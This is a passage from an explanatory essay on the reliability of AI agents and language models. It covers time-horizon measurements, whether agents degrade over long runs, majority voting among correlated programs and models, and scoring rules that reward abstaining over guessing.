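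The tasks and their answer keys would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken or had wrong answers, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Popular benchmarks can fall far short of this standard. Researchers found faults in about half of τ-bench's airline tasks.

Faulty questions can also hide real failures if researchers assume that a model's last few mistakes on a nearly solved benchmark come from errors in the benchmark. A score that levels off near the top may reflect faults in the test, the model or both, and someone has to read the remaining failures to find out which.

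Marcus objects that METR's graph does not address reliability at all, because 50% is a low bar and there is no data at 95% or 99%. METR expects the horizons at those levels to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The trend should extend to 99% if developers cut the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task, because every horizon then grows by that factor. Hamilton's finding that k has barely changed over the years suggests that progress has mostly taken this form.

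The evidence from the 80% horizon is weaker than it looks. METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each model's results and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% success also cuts failures only by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 20 from 80% to 99%.

Even if the trend holds, the 99% horizon will lag far behind the 50% horizon. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the agent in the example would need about 22 months to raise its 99% horizon to 10 hours under a constant hazard rate, 28 months under the log-logistic curve and 37 months under the Weibull curve. Because the delay is two or three years, people who expect rapid progress and people who find today's agents unreliable could both be right.

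### Do agents get worse during a long run?

Two studies from 2026 conclude that failure speeds up as a task goes on, which seems to contradict Hamilton.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models, most of them from 2024, on four kinds of artificial task. The average accuracy of each step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but the figures appear to include steps taken after the first error, from which agents rarely recovered. Accuracy measured this way can fall even when the hazard rate is constant. If an agent had a 2% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered, its average accuracy over a 30-step run would fall from 90% in the first third to 60% in the last.

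Another of Mittal's results is better evidence. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to reveal each link. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. With sixteen links, its success rate would have been 76% under a constant hazard rate, but it was 13%. Several other models' success rates also fell faster than they would have under a constant hazard rate. Each link requires the same kind of work, so these agents do seem to have become less reliable as the chain grew.

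Mittal also tested whether success fell just because the record of the conversation grew longer. Shortening the record made success fall faster, so companies that trim it to save money may be making their systems less reliable.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue less convincingly, in *Beyond pass@1*, that some models' success rates fell faster with task length than pⁿ predicts. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and was 52% on longer ones. Qwen3 30B, for example, fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 22% on those of 30 minutes to two hours, below the predicted 33%.

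But that prediction assumes the longer tasks are four times as long as the short ones, and they must be at least six times as long. A ratio of six lowers the prediction to 19%, and any greater ratio lowers it further, so the model did better than predicted. The strongest models did far better. DeepSeek V3 fell only from 93% on the shortest tasks to 80% on those of more than two hours, which are at least 24 times as long. A constant hazard rate predicts at most 17% on those longer tasks.

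The time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of how long it is for an agent. In this study, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, partial-credit scores fell by half on software tasks but barely changed on document tasks.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and begins to use its tools haphazardly. They found these in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models, so some agents do deteriorate during a run. Other runs failed too early for deterioration to be the cause. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest before completing the first part, so the longest tasks were probably harder for it from the start.

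If tasks vary in difficulty, the hazard rate can rise within each run while the average across tasks falls, as Ord had already suggested in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average hazard rate starts at 5.5%. After 50 steps, it has failed almost all of the hard tasks, so nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones and the average is down to 1.1%, even though the rate on each task has stayed the same. The average could still fall if the rate rose somewhat on every task, as long as losing the hard tasks lowered the average by more than those increases raised it.

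Mittal's projections probably show the same effect. Projected average success is 42% for tasks of eight steps and 24% for tasks of 100. A single constant hazard rate that gave 42% at eight steps would give 0.002% at 100. The projected average presumably falls much less because it combines models and tasks with very different failure rates.

METR's data fits this explanation too. Its curve shows how often an agent completes tasks of different lengths, not when it fails during each one, so a falling hazard rate may reflect only the mix of tasks. That mix is varied even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly two hours and always failed another third. To settle the matter, researchers would have to record when agents make their first unrepaired error on tasks of equal difficulty per step.

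If an agent fails because it deteriorates during a run, its users can divide the work into shorter runs. If it fails because some tasks are much harder for it than others, they should instead find out which kinds it handles well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An agent whose overall 99% horizon is a few seconds might still do one familiar kind of hours-long job with 99% reliability.

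### Repairable work and human reliability

Some programmers think that 99% horizons matter for driving a car but not for writing software. A program doesn't have to be right at every stage of its development. If an agent's improvements outweigh the faults it introduces, and someone can find and repair those faults, the program gets better even if half of the agent's attempts fail.

When a test can reliably recognise a correct result, an agent can raise its success rate by trying again after a failure. But on the tasks of about two hours that GPT-5 attempted, retries would have raised its success rate only from about a half to about two thirds, because it never solved the rest.

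The argument also requires a good test. In METR's November update, models had to design evaluations for its researchers, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No automatic test could have caught these failures so that the agents could try again. METR thinks some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failure has serious consequences and the results are hard to check. It also warns that halving how often a person has to step in may not halve the person's work, since the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

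Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, one of which is that very few of METR's tasks are "punishing". In most of them, an agent that makes a mistake can go back and correct it. Its time horizon will probably be shorter on work where one wrong command can permanently delete a customer's data.

Another proposal is to replace fixed success rates with the rates people achieve. People also fail at long tasks, so it may be unfair to demand 99% from an agent on work that a skilled person completes half the time. Researchers would look for the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as a person.

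The result depends heavily on how good the people are. METR's human testers had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours and a k of 0.37. On these curves, the agent with the 10-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 is more reliable than the testers on every task of up to about 210 hours. If better-paid or more experienced testers had a 50% horizon of three hours, that limit would drop to about 70 hours. Both limits are far beyond the longest tasks the testers attempted. METR says that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and that they knew less about the work than an employee would, so its data probably understates how reliable people are in their own jobs.

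With better data on people, comparing them with agents would help an employer decide which to give a job to, but it would not show that either is reliable enough for that job. A shop that requires two people to approve every large payment has already decided that one person is not reliable enough, so an agent that is only as reliable as one person would still need a second approval.

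## Voting among programs and among language models

Running several programs or language models on the same task and taking the majority answer helps little if they make the same mistakes. Voting can turn parts that often fail into a system that almost never does, or it can leave nearly all the failures in place. The accuracy of the individual voters does not show which will happen.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

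John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a 1952 lecture series published in 1956, showed that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts. In his model, as Gács (1986) describes it, every component has the same constant chance of failing. According to Leverentz and Thomas's *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (2018), a designer who adds enough redundancy can bring the chance of error as close to zero as desired.

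The method is to carry each signal on several wires and to clean it up at every stage with gates that output the majority of their inputs. The gates themselves also make mistakes. Suppose each of a gate's three inputs is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, and the gate gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability e. Its output is then wrong with probability

e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

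If e is 1% and the inputs are wrong 5% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Another stage lowers this to 1.1%, and the error rate then stays just above 1% however many stages follow. If e is 20%, errors grow from stage to stage until the signal is wrong half the time and carries no information. The threshold for gates of this kind is one in six, below which errors stop accumulating and redundancy can correct those that remain.

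Voting on a yes-or-no question also has a threshold, which *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) puts at an accuracy of one half. The majority of a large enough group of independent voters is almost always right if each voter's accuracy is above one half, and almost always wrong if it is below. With 10,001 independent voters, the majority is right only 2.3% of the time if each voter is right 49% of the time, but 97.7% of the time if each is right 51% of the time. Raising each voter's accuracy from 49% to 51% therefore improves the vote more than raising it from 20% to 40%, which would leave the majority almost always wrong.

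### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a language model. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, the best reasoning models of the time could usually write out a whole solution for five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

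MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy that always leads to the solution. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one reply has k more votes than any other, then passes the position from that reply to the next step.

To see how well this works, suppose that a call gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Every sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer has k more right votes than wrong ones. Reversing each vote gives a sequence of the same length in which the wrong answer wins, and the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

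pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 99.9% and k = 3, about one step in a billion goes wrong, and the whole task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of completing every step without an error is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

The table uses the same formula to show how much voting the 20-disk puzzle needs.

| Success per call | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
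|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | 21,000 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |

Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts the number of calls by 60%, while going from 50% to 51% makes the task possible but still requires an absurdly large number of calls.

Splitting the work into single moves also matters, because two replies containing many moves would rarely match exactly, and MAKER would need far more calls to find a winner. By the paper's formula, if a model gets 99% of moves right, the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

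Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER discarded replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### How close MAKER came to failing

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, so that a wrong first vote doesn't make a wrong second vote more likely. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. The result was encouraging but not conclusive, because by the rule of three the true rate of double failures could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

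The full run showed shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and on fewer when those replies were discarded. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Because long replies were rare, discarding them improved average accuracy only slightly, but it made the vote much more reliable.

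Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these replies made the same wrong move but wrote the new position differently, one putting disk 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end. MAKER counts only exact matches, so it treated them as votes for different answers. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing with further samples. If the model had favoured one wrong answer on this step, more voting would have made that answer more likely to win, and the run would have failed.

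MAKER needs a task that someone already knows how to divide into small steps. Each step must have one right answer in a form that a program can compare, and the model must give that answer more often than any other. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions unusually well. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve it, as the paper acknowledges, so the experiment tests the method but isn't a useful application. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also had to work out how to divide the problem. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time.

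### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers had tried the same idea on ordinary software long before. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The aim was to protect software against failure the way spare parts protect hardware. Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can make physical parts fail almost independently by giving each its own casing, power supply and shielding. Programming mistakes come from human reasoning, so engineers cannot isolate them this way.

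*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

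Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence, which understates the strength of the evidence, since the number of shared failures was 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

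Their published counts also show how well voting would have worked. These figures are averages over every possible group of three programs.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Majority of three, as measured | 37 |

Voting removed about 95% of failures, a gain of more than one nine of reliability. A designer who had assumed that failures were independent would have expected a gain of almost three nines and claimed a failure rate over 30 times too low.

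Some programmers had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They looked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities, so they didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends. Later analysis found that programs could also fail together because of faults that looked unrelated, since some inputs are hard for almost any program to handle.

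### The dispute

Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that how well voting works depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, not on whether their faults look identical. The UCLA study had not published failure rates or tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA experiment had done both, using 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. Its results also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Voting among three programs in that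 experiment cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, because their critics had no data showing it. The critics' complaint about realism is more convincing, since the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. But it is unclear why professionals would make more varied mistakes than students, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs.

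Neither experiment suggests that voting is useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed it was. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who argued that using several versions can still bring useful gains even if their failures are not independent. Whether a company should pay for three programs or test one program three times as thoroughly is a separate question, and Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment comparing voting with an alternative. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the topic "debatable" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, almost two decades after the original experiment.

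Some systems use a second program to detect errors rather than outvote them. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed, because the crew could land safely without it. Swedish railways used two programs for signals in the Gothenburg area, and a disagreement turned the lights red. This works only where the system can safely stop, and it misses any error both programs make in the same way.

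### What a few shared failures do

Even a small share of common-cause failures can make voting much less reliable. Suppose three programs each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, at least two fail together with probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If instead a tenth of each program's failures are common to all three, those common failures alone make the majority wrong 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures add about 0.02%, for a total of 0.12%.

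| Programs voting | Majority fails, if failures are independent | Majority fails, if a tenth are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Going from three programs to five would cut failures 30-fold if the programs failed independently, but by less than a fifth with the shared cause. Adding more programs never brings the failure rate below 0.1%. To lower it further, engineers have to find and remove the shared cause. Hardware has this problem too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

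The uncertainty is greatest for systems that must be highly reliable. Butler and Finelli consider a voting system of three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, its failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 hours. No practical amount of testing could show that it is near the low end of that range.

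### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easier to write many programs for one specification, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with this again as a result. Companies also ask several models the same question, or use a panel of models to judge another model's work. Whether this makes an answer more dependable also depends on how often the models fail together.

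Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

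A majority vote among language models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, lower than each of the top four models. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

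The vote included some weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%, but their weakness alone doesn't explain the result. The average model got 74.6% right, and a vote among 15 independent models of that accuracy would have reached about 98%. Shared errors removed most of that gain, though the vote still scored ten points above the average model. Voting may therefore help someone who doesn't know which model is best, but someone who does know is better off using that model alone.

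Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. This is weak evidence, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself, because a few of the hardest questions referred to a document the models had not received and one contradicted itself. Faulty questions make models look more alike than they are, but missing information can also mislead every model in real use.

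### How many voters a panel is worth

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of voters. If n voters are equally accurate and the average correlation between the errors of any two is γ, the share of votes that are wrong varies as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With γ = 0, this is n. With γ = 1, it is 1, since every voter makes the same mistakes. For anything in between, it can never exceed 1/γ, so a correlation of 0.2 limits even a panel of thousands to the equivalent of five independent voters.

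Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlated errors among language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

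An analyst who treats ten judges' votes on the same 100 pairs of answers as 1,000 independent votes may draw false conclusions about which system is better. On one type of question, 28% of comparisons analyzed this way found a statistically significant difference that disappeared when Hossain and colleagues counted each pair once.

Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number is a poor measure of how often a majority will be wrong. In the example of three programs with a tenth of their failures in common, γ is about 0.1, so the three are equivalent to 2.5 independent voters, yet the majority fails four times as often as it would under independence. Rare shared failures can account for most of the remaining risk even when the average correlation is low.

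Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimated the lowest error rate that voting can reach. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to check facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In their statistical model, each voter's judgment is partly its own and partly a factor that all voters share. If ρ is the strength of the shared part, then even with infinitely many voters of accuracy p, the majority is wrong with probability

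Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This ρ measures a hidden tendency to err together and is usually higher than γ.) For models that are 80% accurate, most of the measured values of ρ leave between 21% and 90% of the original errors. At the average value, about 0.59, an infinite panel would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derived the same limit in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* and showed that it applies even to the best possible way of combining the votes. According to the formula, voting removes a larger share of errors when the models are more accurate. With ρ still at 0.59, voting would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.12%. That figure is an extrapolation, because the most accurate models may share more of their errors and nobody has checked that the formula holds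 for very rare errors.

### Why MAKER escaped

Li and Hai also asked the same model the same question several times, and its answers were nearly identical. Taking the majority of three calls barely helped. MAKER also called a single model repeatedly, with even less randomness in the choice of words, and completed a million steps.

Programs and language models differ in where their errors come from. Repeated calls to a language model on one question are separate random draws, so voting finds the answer the model gives most often. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as the number of calls grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. As with the two agents that averaged 80% accuracy, voting therefore helps a model that makes occasional errors, but not one that always fails the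 same questions.

In the Towers of Hanoi, the prompt gave the model the whole strategy, so it needed no other knowledge. Its errors were slips, such as reading a list from the wrong end, and the right answer was still the most common one on each of the million steps. In the Colombian law test, some models lacked the relevant legal knowledge or chose a plausible wrong option. Asking the same model again doesn't supply missing knowledge, and asking another model helps only if that model has it.

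The form of the answer also mattered. MAKER's model had to write out the positions of all 20 disks, so there were many ways to be wrong and two wrong replies seldom matched. When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. A four-option multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, and a yes-or-no question has one, so wrong votes can easily fall on the same answer.

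The refund program from the first section has both kinds of error. If it sometimes misreads a date on a receipt, voting over three readings will catch most of the mistakes. If it misunderstands the shop's rule on opened packages, it will make the same wrong decision all three times, and staff may not check the decision because the vote was unanimous.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Superficial variety among voters has done little to improve results. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a system for competition mathematics that gave each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, to make their errors less alike. This didn't help, and using a more capable model mattered much more. Letting models discuss their answers can even do harm. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, no debating group did better than its strongest member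 alone. The best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors either. On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open models, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8.

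But small models are also wrong more often. On that dataset, the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%, better than the 90.0% of the six leading models but worse than the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the leading models had a smaller advantage and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok. A weaker voter is worth adding if it is right often enough where the others are wrong, and you can only find that out by testing on questions with known answers.

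Turkmen and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing models. Choosing the most accurate ones is best only if their errors are independent. When they aren't, the method adds one model at a time, each time picking the one that contributes the most new information about the right answer. This beat choosing the most accurate models on two sets of test questions and one set of film reviews.

Near-copies can also dominate a vote by outnumbering other models. If a panel has six versions of one model and one each of two others, the six win whenever they agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes choosing one answer within each family of models, then giving each family one vote. By its analysis, this helps when families differ in size, models share more errors within a family than across families, and every family is right more often than not. If the largest family is also by far the best, removing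 its extra votes could reduce accuracy.

The most useful differences are probably in what the voters know and how they reach an answer. A model that has looked up the relevant law can correct one that relies on memory, and an exact checker, where one exists, can replace the vote. For programs, Knight and Leveson suggested that engineers study common faults and change the designs to avoid them, as hardware designers do, because separate teams don't produce enough variety by chance.

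The number of votes required should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Li and Hai used half of their questions to choose how many approvals a panel should need, and the other half to test the choice. Their choice reduced the average loss from errors by 16% compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of the reduction came from considering whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection was worse, and the rest from allowing for shared errors.

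Shared errors matter more when a decision requires unanimity. Suppose five models each wrongly approve 10% of fraudulent refund requests, and the shop pays only if all five approve. If their errors are independent, one fraudulent request in 100,000 gets through. If a tenth of each model's wrong approvals are common to all five, at least one in 100 does. A fraudster who learns which requests all five approve can send only those.

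## Factual questions and the choice to abstain

If no model on a panel has the knowledge a question requires, counting their votes won't supply it. A model can still avoid a wrong answer by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. A model can therefore be more accurate than another and also give more wrong answers, if it abstains less often.

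OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example comparison from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
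| o4-mini, 2026 rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Judged on accuracy alone, the older model, o4-mini, is better than GPT-5-mini, but it answers three questions in four wrongly. GPT-5-mini abstains more often, and in the 2025 figures 46% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 24% of o4-mini's. Neither model is a dependable source of facts, but GPT-5-mini gives a wrong answer about a third as often.

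GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to guess. When the researchers told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. It was therefore right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so most of the questions it had declined were ones it would have got wrong.

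### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else never rewards abstaining. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" is certain to earn none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate it below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release, so a model that guesses has an advantage at every stage.

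These errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions, but abstaining lowers its accuracy.

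The 2026 paper measured this drawback on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it abstains. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Error rate without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | 28% to 9% |
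| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | 44% to 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | 47% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | 30% to 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it every time. The check misses any mistake the model makes both times, a weakness it shares with a vote among repeated calls to one model.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks. The proof describes an ideal test-taker, and the experiment measures what a developer would lose by adding one safeguard. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to find out.

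### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks choose a confidence threshold t and state it in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model needs more than nine right answers for each wrong one to come out ahead. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 paper has it.)

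Applied to the 2025 SimpleQA figures, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Points lost per wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points (a threshold of t = 0.04), so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who hardly minds wrong answers. At t = 0.9, however, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would easily beat both models.

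The rescoring is a little unfair because the prompts did not mention a penalty, and the models might have abstained more if they had. The proposal therefore puts the rule in the question. In the 2026 experiment, the four models in the earlier table abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were overconfident and still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. With the rule stated, the double-answer safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. It also helped slightly when there was no penalty, because the model then used its second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining. A benchmark with stated penalties would give developers a reason to adopt the safeguard.

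Small models respond less sensibly to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Their abstention depended on the wording of the prompt rather than the threshold. The threshold barely affected their choices even when the prompt gave the exact probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model takes the consequences of being wrong into account.

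### Answering only when confident

A system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold is doing selective prediction. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the system tends to be more confident when it is right, makes the remaining answers more reliable. The double-answer check is a crude version with two levels of confidence. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's coverage from about 99% to 70%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 28% to 13%.

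Calibration alone is not enough to make abstaining work. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, it answers every question and gets 20% wrong, and if the threshold is raised to 90%, it answers none. No threshold lowers the error rate on the questions it answers, because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

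A second system is also right 80% of the time, but it reports 95% confidence on three quarters of the questions and 35% on the rest, and both figures are accurate. With a threshold of 90%, it answers 75% of the questions and gets 5% of those wrong. Under the scoring rule with t = 0.9, it earns 37.5 points per 100 questions, while the first system can earn at most zero. Both systems have the same accuracy and perfect calibration. They differ only in discrimination, which had barely improved in the agents the Princeton study tested.

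Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example. A model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers mislead anyone who ignores the confidence scores.

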